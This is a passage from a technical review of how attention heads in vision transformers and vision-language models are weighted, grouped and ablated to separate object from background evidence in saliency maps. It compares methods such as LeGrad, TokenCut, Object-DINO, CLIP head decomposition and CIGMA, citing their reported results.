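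Changing the class may not change a norm-weighted map. Suppose a model has two classes, dog and cat, and the score is the difference between their outputs. Switching from dog to cat reverses the sign of every gradient but leaves every norm unchanged, so both classes get the same map. With 200 or 1,000 classes, the gradients are not exact opposites, and the maps can differ. Jo and colleagues didn't test GMAR on pictures containing two classes.

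FocusViT is less affected by this problem, provided it uses the gradient of the class score. In the example, its map is (0.9, 0, 0.1), because removing the negative entries cancels the effect of the cat head's large weight. But if a head had mostly negative gradients and a few positive ones, FocusViT would still amplify the positive ones.

GradSkip uses norms too, but some evidence suggests that this did little harm on ordinary photographs. Buratti and colleagues measured how often a map's relevance contradicted a feature's real effect on the output. GradSkip scored 0.11 on ViT-Base with the mean colour, compared with 0.21 for Chefer and colleagues' method, which does remove negatives. However, most ImageNet photographs show one main object, so they contain fewer strong cues for a competing class.

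A norm can be useful for finding every head that affects the dog score in either direction, including the cat head. But it would be a mistake to display the cat head's attention as support for "dog". CDAM keeps positive and negative values and shows them in different colours, so it can include both kinds of effect without confusing them.

Removing negatives can also make a map misleading. If one head raises the score through a patch and another lowers it by the same amount through that patch, the effects cancel, but a map of only the positive entries still shows the patch as bright. In practice, removing negatives seems to help. When Bousselham and colleagues kept the negatives in their own method, accuracy fell from 54.5 to 52.0 on a large OpenCLIP model and from 61.7 to 60.3 on a larger one in the test that removes the darkest pixels first. In the test that removes the brightest pixels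 first, the score got worse by 1.6 points on the first model and didn't change on the second.

Norms can also give a large weight to a head whose choice of patches makes no difference. For example, adding 5 to all of head 3's gradients makes them (5, 5, 6) and raises its L1 weight from 0.10 to 0.64. But moving attention from one patch to another has exactly the same effect as before, because the head's attention always sums to 1. Gradients can share an offset like this when the value vectors of all patches have a large component in common. Subtracting the attention-weighted mean of each head's gradients before taking the norm would solve the problem, but the formulas for GMAR and FocusViT don't include that step.

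### Gradients describe small changes

A gradient predicts the effect of a slight change in attention, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing a head. Suppose the dog score is min(1, $x_1 + x_2$), where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the contributions of two heads and both equal 1. Their sum is 2, so a small change in either has no effect on the score, and both gradients are zero. Any weight based on these gradients would leave out both heads, even though removing them would take the score from 1 to 0.

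The final softmax causes a simpler kind of saturation. In a two-class model, the gradient of a probability *p* contains the factor *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at *p* = 0.99. This factor scales the gradients of all heads equally, so it cancels when the head weights are rescaled to sum to 1. Redundant heads are a harder problem because rescaling can't restore a gradient of zero.

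Averaging gradients over many versions of the input makes the result depend less on the gradient at any one point. Brocki and colleagues tried this with CDAM in two ways, each using 50 versions. Scaling the tokens up from zero in steps raised the faithfulness score on their blurring test from 632 to 669 but slightly lowered the class-discrimination score, from 739 to 708. Adding random noise instead raised the faithfulness score to 827 and the class-discrimination score to 823. The same averaging could be used for head weights, but it would take about 50 times as much computation.

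Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar attribute the poor performance of gradient-based explanations in deep transformers to imbalances in how gradients flow through the network (*LibraGrad*), which is why GradSkip rescales gradients in each layer. Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* that gradient methods often fail to isolate the causal effect of a patch's internal representation, so they replace activations and measure the result.

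### What newer methods do with heads

LeGrad leaves out attention weights and uses only their gradients. For each layer it computes a class score from that layer's own tokens, takes the gradient with respect to every attention weight, removes the negatives, and averages over heads and queries:

$$E_{l,j} = \frac{1}{H(N+1)}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i}\left(\frac{\partial s_l}{\partial A_{l,h,ij}}\right)^+$$

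Here $s_l$ is the layer's class score and *N* + 1 is the number of tokens, including [CLS]. The final map is the mean over layers. A head with large positive gradients contributes more to the sum, although no head has a separate weight.

Bousselham and colleagues argue that this helps with outlier patches. A background patch that receives a lot of attention whatever the class will dominate any map that includes attention, but its gradient should be small. On ImageNet photographs with OpenCLIP, LeGrad's overlap with the object was 58.7, compared with 47.5 for a method that multiplies attention by its gradient and 43.8 for the plain last-layer mean. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which scaled each map from 0 to 1 and cut it at 0.5. A single very bright outlier could therefore push most of the object below the threshold. LeGrad's lead was smaller in the removal tests, which don't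 depend on a threshold. On a supervised ViT-Base, accuracy with the brightest pixels removed first was 15.2 for LeGrad and 17.3 for attention times gradient (lower is better).

LeGrad doesn't always remove background artefacts. With SigLIP, another image-text model, all the methods tested highlighted the same background regions whatever the prompt. The LeGrad paper therefore made an extra map for the uninformative prompt "a photo of" and blanked out the regions where that map exceeded 0.8.

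Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, returned to relevance propagation with new rules for attention layers. They report that the method needs about as much computation as one backward pass and gives more faithful results than earlier methods on language models and vision transformers. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which uses the method for forecasting, describes an efficient version as the input multiplied by a gradient that is computed with altered rules at the attention and normalisation layers.

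This makes a separate rule for combining heads unnecessary. The layer's output is a sum of the heads' contributions, so relevance propagation divides the output's relevance among them. Under the basic rule, if three heads contribute 3, 2 and −1 to an output of 4 whose relevance is also 4, they receive relevance of 3, 2 and −1. A head that contributes nothing receives no relevance. Each head passes its share, including the sign, back to the tokens it used, where the shares add up.

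Researchers still disagree about how to divide relevance inside a head between the attention weights and the values they multiply. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) shows that AttnLRP's rule for such products can give different results for two networks that compute the same function, and examines a version that sends relevance only through the values. *Revisiting LRP* points out that earlier methods ignored the relevance of position information.

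Results on images are mixed. In Buratti and colleagues' tests on ViT-Base, AttnLRP and Chefer and colleagues' older method both scored 0.29 for insertion minus deletion with the mean colour. AttnLRP's brightest point fell on the object in 48% of images, compared with 77% for the older method. These results conflict with the advantage Achtibat and colleagues report for AttnLRP, though each team was comparing its own method with others. Buratti and colleagues didn't test LeGrad or GMAR, so it is unclear how GradSkip compares with either.

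A finished LRP map does not show which head supplied the relevance, but stopping the propagation at the heads gives each one a relevance score. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) did this for a translation model. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) uses a mask to restrict propagation to heads it identifies as important. For a vision transformer, printing each head's attention map beside its signed relevance for "dog" and "cat" would show where the head attends and estimate whether its output raises or lowers each class's score.

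## Selecting and grouping heads to locate objects

Sorting heads by their gradients requires a class score, which a self-supervised model doesn't have. A user who also lacks annotated objects has to sort the heads by how they behave. The aim is to replace the single average with two maps, one from heads that attend to the object and one from heads that attend to the background.

The choice of head makes a large difference to how well an attention map locates objects. Siméoni, Puy and colleagues (2021), in *Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels*, tested each of the six last-layer heads of a small DINO model. They turned each head's [CLS] map into a mask, drew a box around its largest connected region, and counted the image as correct if the box overlapped an annotated one by more than half. The percentage of correct images is called CorLoc (correct localisation).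 On PASCAL VOC 2007, the six heads scored 25.9, 36.2, 32.1, 21.6, 45.8 and 35.5, so a head picked at random would score 32.9 on average.

The researchers also tried choosing a head for each image without annotations, by taking the box that agreed best with the other five. This scored 46.1, slightly more than the best fixed head. On COCO images it scored 40.8, slightly less than that head's 42.1. Agreement between heads can therefore replace annotations in this model, but this method would pick the wrong region in a layer where most heads attend to the background.

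### Finding objects from the keys

Siméoni and colleagues got much better boxes by ignoring [CLS] attention. Their method, LOST, compares the patches' keys, joined across all the heads of the last layer:

1. Link two patches if the dot product of their keys is not negative.
2. Take the patch with the fewest links as a seed. This assumes that the object is smaller than the background, so its patches resemble fewer others.
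3. Among the 100 patches with the fewest links, add those linked to the seed.
4. Keep every patch whose key matches the seeds on average, and draw a box around the connected region that contains the first seed.

LOST scored 61.9 on VOC 2007, 16 points more than the best head. Part of that gap may come from the researchers' choice to make each head's mask from the brightest 60% of the patches rather than the patches that held 60% of the attention. If the brightest patches are all connected, the box covers at least 60% of the image and can't be correct for an object whose own box fills less than 30%.

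TokenCut, which Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Self-Supervised Transformers for Unsupervised Object Discovery using Normalized Cut*, uses the same keys but divides all the patches at once. It gives two patches a link of weight 1 if their keys have a cosine similarity of at least 0.2, and a tiny weight otherwise. It then looks for the division into groups *A* and *B* that minimises

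$$\mathrm{Ncut}(A,B)=\frac{C(A,B)}{C(A,V)}+\frac{C(A,B)}{C(B,V)}$$

where *C* adds up the link weights between two sets and *V* is the set of all patches. The numerators favour a division that cuts few links, and the denominators discourage splitting off a single patch. TokenCut finds an approximate solution from

$$(D-E)\,y=\lambda D\,y$$

where *E* holds the link weights and *D* their row totals. The eigenvector *y* with the second-smallest eigenvalue gives each patch a number, and TokenCut splits the patches at the average. It takes the side with the largest absolute value as the object and keeps one connected region. This raised CorLoc to 68.8 on VOC 2007, 72.1 on VOC 2012 and 58.8 on a sample of about 20,000 COCO images.

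The keys can hold more information about objects than the [CLS] map shows, because the map records only how well each key matches one query. Two patches can match that query equally well and still have very different keys. Comparing the keys with each other uses all their dimensions.

This advantage depends on the choice of vectors and on how the model was trained. When Siméoni and colleagues ran LOST on values instead of keys, it scored 50.5, and when they used queries, it scored 30.8. With keys from a supervised DeiT model, it scored only 16.9.

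Both methods look for a single object. LOST's seed can land in the background when an object fills most of the image, and TokenCut tends to pick the largest prominent object even if the user wants another. Neither can separate overlapping objects. Both methods also pool the heads, so they don't identify which heads separate the object from its surroundings.

### Object-DINO step by step

Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, developed Object-DINO to find those heads. For each image, it works as follows:

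1. For every head in every layer, take the patches' queries, keys and values, and scale each vector to length 1.
2. Compare every patch with every other patch, separately for queries, keys and values. If the rows of $\tilde r$ are the scaled vectors of one type, the comparison is $A_r = \mathrm{softmax}(\tilde r\,\tilde r^\top/\tau)$, with τ = 60.
3. Average the three tables with equal weights, which leaves one table per head.
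4. Flatten each table into a vector and sort all the heads into five clusters with k-means, which groups vectors around cluster averages.
5. Choose the cluster with the most final-layer heads, and combine the tables of its members.

With 12 layers of 12 heads and 196 patches, k-means sorts 144 vectors of 38,416 numbers each.

The softmax changes very little here. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so after division by 60, the largest weight in a row can exceed the smallest by at most 3.4%. Writing $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of patches *i* and *j*, $\bar s_i$ for the average of row *i* and *N* for the number of patches, each entry is close to

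$$\frac{1}{N}\left(1+\frac{s_{ij}-\bar s_i}{\tau}\right)$$

k-means therefore compares the heads by their plain similarities, after subtracting each row's average. Changing τ rescales all the heads by nearly the same factor, which may be why Rawlekar and colleagues found that values anywhere from 10 to 100 worked well.

The researchers ran the method on 4,000 COCO images. Four of the 12 final-layer heads joined the chosen cluster much less often than the others, so the researchers classed these four as not object-centred. In one example photograph, two of them missed parts of a man and two included much of the background. Many heads in layers 8 to 10 (counting from zero, so the final layer is 11) regularly joined the cluster. In a 24-layer model, the useful heads were mostly in layers 20 to 23. A model trained with MAE showed a similar spread over layers, but its similarity maps were noisier.

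### How much of the gain comes from choosing heads

To test the selected heads, Rawlekar and colleagues used their similarity tables in place of TokenCut's usual links. The table gives CorLoc.

| Model and method | VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 | COCO sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, TokenCut | 16.2 | 18.3 | 11.9 |
| DINOv2, Object-DINO | 25.7 | 30.7 | 19.7 |
| DINOv3, TokenCut | 26.0 | 30.3 | 19.8 |
| DINOv3, selected final-layer heads | 27.5 | 31.4 | 20.5 |
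| DINOv3, Object-DINO (all layers) | 30.8 | 36.0 | 23.4 |

Object-DINO gained between 3.6 and 12.4 points. Choosing among the final-layer heads accounted for only 0.7 to 1.5 points with DINOv3, and including heads from earlier layers added another 2.9 to 4.6.

Another test changed only the vectors used to cluster the heads. Among the single sources, keys gave the highest CorLoc, followed by values and then queries. The equal mix did best on all three datasets, so mixing helps to choose heads.

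These tests don't fully separate the effect of choosing heads from the effect of using patch similarity. They lack a comparison that uses the mixed tables of all the heads in the last four layers, without clustering. If that scored as well as Object-DINO, the gain would come from adding layers, queries and values, not from leaving heads out.

Object-DINO's scores are also low for this task. TokenCut reached 68.8 on VOC 2007 with the original DINO, more than twice Object-DINO's best result there. LOST scored 58.6 on the ordinary DINOv2 model that Nozawa and colleagues trained with registers, though this was their best result across several layers and types of vector. TokenCut's similarity threshold may partly explain its weak baseline scores. Wang and colleagues used 0.2 for DINO but 0.3 for MoCo-v3, so newer models may need another value. TokenCut on the original DINO is a good starting point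 for anyone who only wants a box around the object. Object-DINO is more useful for finding out which heads in a newer model separate objects from background.

### What the final-layer rule assumes

Object-DINO chooses the cluster with the most final-layer heads because earlier work had found objects in that layer, so its choice isn't evidence that the final layer is the best place to look. If each head were assigned to one of the five clusters at random, the chosen cluster would contain on average 4.3 of the final layer's 12 heads, but only 2.4 from each other layer. The final layer would then look almost twice as object-centred as the others, even though the clusters were meaningless.

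The real concentration is stronger than that. In the 24-layer model, the average final-layer head joined the chosen cluster on about 70% of images, compared with about a third if the clusters were random. The cluster's heads from earlier layers are better evidence than its final-layer count, because the rule doesn't require it to contain any earlier-layer heads. But neighbouring layers often behave alike, so their heads might cluster together for reasons unrelated to objects. Comparing every cluster with object outlines would show whether the rule picks the right one.

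An object-centred head in this sense is also not necessarily a foreground head, because Object-DINO compares patches with patches and never uses the [CLS] query. Two heads with identical patch vectors but opposite [CLS] queries would have the same similarity tables and join the same cluster, even though one would attend to the object and the other to the background. Separating object maps from background maps therefore requires checking the [CLS] maps to see whether each head attends more to the object or the background.

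### Letting the user mark the region

A user can settle that question for a single image by marking the object. *Prompt-Guided Attention Head Selection for Focus-Oriented Image Retrieval* (Nozawa, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the head selection that the same group later built into its training losses. As in that training, the method keeps only the five last-layer heads with the largest sums of [CLS] attention inside the marked region.

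The researchers used it to search for images that contain an object chosen from a crowded photograph. The table gives the percentage of the top 100 results on COCO that were correct, using the large version of each model. They made the inexact boxes by randomly shifting and resizing the originals by about 7.6% of the image's width and height.

| Query | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image, all heads | 58.4 | 54.7 |
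| Whole image, five selected heads | 61.3 | 58.0 |
| Five selected heads, inexact box | 60.6 | 57.6 |
| Everything outside the box masked | 47.5 | 33.4 |
| Image cropped to the box | 67.3 | 52.3 |
| Image cropped to an inexact box | 50.6 | 40.7 |

Selecting heads gave a modest gain, and it still worked when the boxes were imprecise. A single point worked almost as well as a box, scoring 61.2 with DINOv2. For DINOv2, cropping did better than selecting heads when the box was exact but much worse when it wasn't.

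The smallest DINOv2 model hardly improved, going from 54.8 to 54.9 with five of its six heads, and keeping fewer didn't help either. The largest model, with 24 heads, did best with only one. Nozawa and colleagues suggest that small models have too few distinct heads to choose from, which fits both results.

The sum uses the original attention weights, so a head with most of its attention on the registers ranks low even if all the rest falls inside the box. This ranking suits retrieval, where such a head passes on little from the object. For sorting maps, rescaling the patch weights before summing is better.

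### Compact maps that recur

In vision-language models, a few heads can locate an object from a description. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, call them localisation heads. These heads are in the language part of the model, so their maps show how the last word or punctuation mark of a text attends to the image.

The researchers first kept the heads that gave the image a large enough share of their attention. They then measured how compact each map was. They marked every patch with above-average attention, grouped touching patches into regions, and computed

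$$H_{\text{spatial}}=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the fraction of marked patches in region *c*. Twenty marked patches in one region give 0, two regions of ten give 0.69, and twenty isolated patches give 3.0. Ordinary entropy can't make this distinction.

For each of 1,000 image-text pairs, Kang and colleagues listed the ten heads with the lowest spatial entropy. They kept the three heads that appeared on these lists most often and added up their maps. With a 13-billion-parameter version of the LLaVA model, this placed 87.2% of boxes correctly on a standard test of locating described objects. Choosing the most compact heads afresh for each image placed 67.4% correctly. A compact map may highlight the wrong part of the image, but a head that is compact on hundreds of images is more likely to be following the text.

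Using five heads instead of three lowered a related score for outlining the object from 67.1 to 58.9, averaged over ten models. Both criteria were also necessary, since a fixed set of heads chosen by compactness alone placed only 31.3% of boxes correctly.

The same method would need changes in a vision transformer, where no text specifies the target. A head that attends to a solid block of sky has a spatial entropy of 0, as does one that puts nearly all its attention on a single outlier patch. Low ordinary entropy has a similar weakness, and averaging the lowest-entropy heads didn't improve crops from the largest DINOv2 model. The more useful part to reuse is the count of how often a head qualifies, because it tests for consistency.

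### Showing how each head divides the image

Książek, Suszyński and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Soft Pruning of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, apply TokenCut's mathematics to one head at a time. They treat a head's full attention table as a network of links between tokens and compute the eigenvectors with the second, third and fourth smallest eigenvalues. They use these as the red, green and blue channels of an image they call a Laplace map. Patches with similar colours belong to the same part of the head's network.

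In a photograph of a dog, some DINOv2 heads in layer 8 separated the dog from its background, and one in layer 11 separated parts of its body. Early heads followed edges and textures. The researchers judged these patterns by eye. The maps' colours have no fixed meaning, because reversing the sign of an eigenvector gives an equally valid solution. A red dog in one map and a blue dog in another can represent the same division, so only the boundaries are comparable between maps. Like Object-DINO's tables, a Laplace map shows that a head separates two regions but not which one [CLS] attends to.

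The study also clusters heads from all layers by how each head's largest [CLS] weight varies over 50,000 images. In the small DINOv2 model, most heads in the last four layers formed one group and most earlier heads another, but a few last-layer heads resembled the early ones. These exceptions support checking each head separately instead of accepting a whole layer. The clustering can't separate foreground heads from background heads, because the size of the largest weight doesn't depend on where it falls.

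These analyses accompany SAPER, a method that learns which heads to keep while retraining other parts of the model. A base-sized DINOv2 model that kept 24 of its 144 heads classified 80.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 84.1% for the full model. The 24 included heads that detected edges and one whose map had only isolated bright tokens. A head can therefore be worth keeping for classification without outlining an object, although the retrained model may use it differently than the original did.

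### When a selection fails

A set of heads chosen on one kind of image may not work as well on another. Kang and colleagues chose theirs on everyday photographs with short descriptions, and the set also worked on questions that required some reasoning, but this doesn't show that it would work on X-rays or satellite images. Książek and colleagues found that some heads changed cluster between ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a collection of very small photographs, though the overall pattern stayed similar. The face, figure and background clusters of Yamamoto and colleagues came from video of people, so they may not apply to other kinds of images either. A simple check is to split the new images into two halves and choose the heads again on each. A reliable rule should pick nearly the same heads both times.

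Choosing heads separately for each image avoids relying on a fixed set but makes mistakes harder to notice. Rawlekar and colleagues recluster the heads for every image, so two maps may differ because the images differ or because different heads were used. Listing the selected heads beside each map makes it easier to identify the cause.

Leaving out background heads can also remove important evidence. In one retrieval example where the target was a baseball bat, cropping or masking the photograph made the results much worse, while selecting heads improved them, probably because the selected heads still attended to some of the surroundings. Because a bat is a thin stick, it is easier to recognise near a player.

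The average results are less clear. Masking lowered accuracy for both models, but it left a small object on an empty canvas, which could also have lowered accuracy. Cropping, which enlarges the object, raised DINOv2's accuracy by 8.9 points and lowered CLIP's by 2.4. Context therefore seems to matter more for some models and objects than for others. The background map is worth keeping when explaining a prediction until head ablation shows that its heads don't affect the output.

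### Reporting grouped maps side by side

The following procedure combines the useful parts of these methods. Nobody has tested it as a whole, so the cut-offs are starting points.

1. Collect a few hundred images of the kind to be explained. For every head in the last four layers, extract the [CLS] map, remove any register columns and rescale the patch weights to sum to 1. Exclude outlier patches from the scoring.
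2. Mark a provisional object region in each image with TokenCut on the small DINO model. Using a separate model means that the heads under study don't define their own target. Discard images where the region is plainly wrong or fills most of the frame.
3. Compute the AUROC of each head's map against the region, and record the share of images on which it exceeds 0.5.
4. Call a head foreground if that share is at least 60%, background if it is at most 40%, and mixed otherwise. Shift some of the images to check that the foreground heads follow the object and not the centre of the frame.
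5. For each new image, average the maps within each group. Print the group maps beside the plain mean on one brightness scale, with the number of heads in each.

The cut-off of 60% allows for errors in the provisional regions. TokenCut's box was correct on about 69% of VOC 2007 images. In the worst case, the region would be exactly reversed on the other 31%. A head that favours the object on 90% of images would then agree with the region on 0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.1, or about 65%, of them. With 300 images, a head with no preference would very rarely reach 60%.

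In the earlier example with four patches and three heads, the foreground map would put 80% of its attention on the object, the background map 10%, and the plain mean 57%. The plain mean is the average of the group maps weighted by the number of heads in each, so a reader can see how much each group contributed to it. If the two halves of the image collection produce different groups, the group labels are unreliable, and the plain mean and individual head maps are safer to publish than the group maps.

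## Testing whether a head matters to the prediction

An attention map shows only a head's attention weights, but the head's effect on the prediction also depends on what information it takes from each patch and how the rest of the network uses it. A head whose map traces a cow perfectly may have no effect on whether the model predicts "cow", while a head that attends to the grass may have a large effect. Finding out which heads matter requires calculating their contributions or removing them and seeing what changes.

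### Why the brightest patch can contribute the least

Each head multiplies its attention weights by the value vectors, then by its own block of the output projection. In the last layer, let $u_c$ be the direction in which a change to the [CLS] token raises the score of class *c*. Leaving aside normalisation and the feed-forward network, the heads add

$$\sum_{h}\sum_{j} a_{h,j}\,e_{h,j},\qquad e_{h,j}=(v_{h,j}W^O_h)\cdot u_c$$

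to that score. Here $e_{h,j}$ is the effect of one unit of attention from head *h* to token *j*, and it has the same form as the gradients used earlier to weight heads. Suppose one head has these values for the class "dog":

| Patch | Attention | Effect per unit of attention | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Dog's face | 0.30 | 4.0 | 1.20 |
| Grass | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.20 |

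The sky receives 60% of the attention but supplies 4% of the contribution. A head might learn to do this because softmax forces it to put its attention somewhere, and a patch with a tiny value vector barely changes the head's output. A head could also put 90% of its attention on the dog's face and add nothing to the "dog" score, perhaps because it passes on only the colour of the fur.

The sum is harder to interpret for heads in earlier layers because the formula covers only their direct effect, which reaches the output through the skip connections. These heads also affect the output indirectly, by changing what later layers compute.

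### Splitting CLIP's output by head

CLIP compares its final image vector with text vectors, so one can also compare each part of the image vector with text. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, wrote the attention layers' direct contribution as a sum over layers *l*, heads *h* and tokens *i*, with terms

$$c_{i,l,h}=P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\,z_i^{l-1}$$

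Here $z_i^{l-1}$ is the token entering the layer, $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the attention weight from [CLS] to that token, $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ combines the value and output matrices, and *P* maps the result into the space shared with text. Summing the terms over tokens gives each head's contribution, and summing them over layers and heads gives each patch's contribution.

The researchers first looked for the layers with large direct effects. They replaced the direct contributions of all the feed-forward networks with their averages over ImageNet, which lowered accuracy by only 1 to 3 points in three OpenCLIP models. Doing the same to every attention layer before the last four also had little effect on accuracy. These earlier layers still matter, because the last four depend on their output.

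To describe what each late head contributes, the researchers developed an algorithm called TextSpan. It starts with 3,498 short image descriptions and picks the one whose direction accounts for the most variation in the head's output across images. It then removes that direction from the outputs and the remaining descriptions, and repeats. With 60 descriptions for each late head, the large model's accuracy was 72.8%, down from 75.3%. Some heads had a clear theme, such as shapes, colours, counting or places, but others didn't.

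These themes don't correspond neatly to foreground and background. For a photograph of the Eiffel Tower, one head's strongest description was "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the patches that contributed to it showed the tower. That head represents location, but the information came from an object.

Gandelsman and colleagues then tested whether the themes could predict the effect of removing heads. On Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird, they took every head they had labelled as a location head and replaced its direct contribution with an average. The table shows each model's accuracy on the group of images it classified worst.

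| OpenCLIP model | Unmodified | Location heads removed | Ten random heads removed (best of five trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 45.6 | 57.5 | 52.3 |
| ViT-L-14 | 47.7 | 72.9 | 57.7 |
| ViT-H-14 | 37.2 | 43.3 | 37.0 |

In ViT-L-14, removing location heads raised accuracy by 25 points. As a control, removing random heads raised it by 10 points in the best of five trials. Against this demanding baseline, the location heads' advantage is about 15 points in that model and 5 to 6 in the others.

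Including the value vectors also improved saliency maps. The researchers scored each patch by how well its total contribution matched a description of the image's class. On outlined ImageNet photographs, these maps had an overlap score of 54.5, against 43.8 for raw attention and 47.5 for the relevance method of Chefer and colleagues. Part of the gain over raw attention may come from the class description, which raw attention maps don't use.

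*Pruning the Paradox* scores CLIP heads by how consistently their descriptions match one concept. Pruning the most consistent heads reduced performance much more than pruning random ones, but the consistent heads had also learned spurious correlations that amplified social biases.

### Head Pursuit

*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to models that generate text. It uses a fixed dictionary of directions, one for each word or word fragment the model can output. The algorithm picks the direction that best matches a head's outputs across all examples, fits the outputs as closely as possible with the directions chosen so far, and repeats on the part of the outputs not yet fitted. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), which has a chapter on the method, notes that the algorithm is related to TextSpan.

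To find the heads for a concept such as colour, the researchers restrict the dictionary to colour words and measure how much of each head's variation those words explain. They then multiply the outputs of the highest-scoring heads by −1. In the vision-language model LLaVA, reversing 16 heads removed almost all colour words from image captions, while a standard measure of caption quality stayed above 80% of its original value.

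Reversing a head's contribution changes the score more than removing it. A head that adds 2 to a score subtracts 2 when reversed, so the score falls by 4 instead of 2. Reversal shows that a head can control an output, but it overstates how much the output normally depends on that head.

These experiments tested heads in the language part of the model, so they are not evidence about image encoders. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) report in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* that heads in vision transformers sometimes specialise in particular tasks or attributes of the input.

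### Removing a head

Head ablation measures direct and indirect effects together, provided that the later layers run again after the change. A test for foreground and background heads could go as follows:

1. Take images with outlined objects and make two edited copies of each, one with the object painted over and one with the background painted over.
2. Record the class score, before the final softmax, for the original and both copies.
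3. Replace one head's output at every token with its average over a varied set of images, run the rest of the network, and record the three scores again.
4. Compare how much the score depends on the object and on the background with and without the head.
5. Repeat with random heads from the same layers.

The replacement in step 3 can be zero or the head's average output, and the choice affects the result. Suppose a head adds 5.0 to the "cow" score for photographs of cows and 4.8 for all others. Replacing its output with zero lowers the cow score by 5.0, although only 0.2 of that helps to distinguish cows. Replacing it with the average lowers the score by 0.2 at most. Using zero can also give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. The average has to come from varied images, because an average over cow photographs would keep the information about cows.

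The edited copies are necessary because the fall in the original score doesn't show what kind of information a head carries. In this example, removing either head lowers the "cow" score from 8 to 6:

| | Original image | Background removed | Effect of the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Without head A | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Without head B | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Head A accounts for two of the three points that the background adds to the score. Head B raises the score by the same amount with or without the background, so it isn't carrying background information, regardless of how its map looks. Painted-over images look unnatural, so repeating the test with a blurred fill is worthwhile.

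Basile and colleagues provide a good model for the random comparison. They drew ten random sets of heads, each with the same number of heads per layer as the chosen set but no heads in common with it. In their tests on questions about countries, they also used training questions to choose the heads and separate questions to measure the effect. Reversing the chosen heads reduced performance more on questions answered by a country name than on other questions. Reversing heads chosen by a simpler method reduced performance equally on both, so those heads were important but not specific to countries.

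### Redundant heads

Removing heads one at a time can miss heads that do the same job. In the earlier example, either of two heads could produce the full dog score alone, so removing just one would leave the score unchanged, and both would appear irrelevant.

One remedy is to remove heads in random order and average each head's effect over many orders. In the example, whichever head goes second causes the whole drop, so each gets an average of 0.5. This takes many runs of the model. It takes fewer runs to remove all the foreground heads together, then all the background heads, and also to keep each group while removing the other. If removing a group changes little but keeping it alone preserves the score, the group is sufficient but the other heads can replace it.

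Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, found a lot of redundancy in language models. They gave every head an adjustable gate between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on) and kept the model's weights unchanged. They trained the gates twice, first with a slight push towards 1 and then with a slight push towards 0. A helpful head stays on in both runs, a harmful head stays off in both, and an irrelevant head goes whichever way its gate is pushed.

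The researchers repeated this with ten random seeds on three tasks. Overall, 84% of heads were helpful or harmful in at least one run. On the grammar task, only 0.7 to 1.5% of heads, depending on the model, were helpful in every run, so different sets of heads could evidently do the same job. On mathematical problems, 18 to 38% were always helpful, so redundancy depends on the task. A single run that labels an image model's head as irrelevant is therefore weak evidence that the model never uses it.

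### CIGMA: removing heads that carry background information

Maliha and Hougen (2026), in *CIGMA*, apply head ablation directly to the question of foreground and background. They tested three vision-language models on image classification, using correctly classified images to score the heads. The method has four steps:

1. For each image, train a mask to keep the model's prediction almost unchanged when everything outside it becomes the image's mean colour. Keep the 35% of pixels with the highest mask values and call them the foreground.
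2. Measure how much the predicted probabilities change when the foreground is removed and when the background is removed.
3. Set one head's weights to zero and measure the effect of removing the background again. The head's score is the average fall in that effect.
4. Remove the 16 heads with the highest scores.

Let *q* be the predicted probabilities for the original image, and $q_{-\text{fg}}$ and $q_{-\text{bg}}$ those after removing the foreground or background. Using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS), which here runs from 0 for identical predictions to ln 2, or about 0.69, the researchers define

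$$\text{FIG}=\text{JS}(q,\,q_{-\text{fg}}),\qquad \text{BIG}=\text{JS}(q,\,q_{-\text{bg}}),\qquad \text{BIR}=\frac{\text{BIG}}{\text{FIG}+\text{BIG}}$$

FIG and BIG are the foreground and background information gains, and BIR is the background influence ratio. The score of head *h* over *N* images is

$$\frac1N\sum_{m=1}^{N}\left(\text{BIG}_m-\text{BIG}_m^{(-h)}\right)$$

where the superscript marks the model without that head. For one of the models, InternVL2-26B, *CIGMA* gives these results:

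| Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | BIR before | BIR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.0% | 99.6% | 0.35 | 0.068 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.9% | 97.9% | 0.43 | 0.051 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 68.0% | 90.4% | 0.46 | 0.071 |

Across all three models and datasets, *CIGMA* reports accuracy gains of 7.6 to 24.8 points.

### What the background ratio measures

With the 16 heads removed, the average FIG was 0.285 and the average BIG was 0.021, a BIG-to-FIG ratio of about 0.07. The "foreground" is the set of pixels that preserves the model's own prediction. If a model recognises cows by the grass, the mask will keep the grass, and grass will count as foreground. The low ratio therefore doesn't show that the model now relies almost entirely on the object.

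The mask is trained mainly to make the prediction without the background match the original prediction. BIG is the difference between those two predictions, so the training also pushes BIG down directly. A low ratio therefore shows that about a third of the pixels are nearly enough for the prediction, wherever those pixels are. Measuring reliance on the object would require recalculating the ratio with outlines drawn by people.

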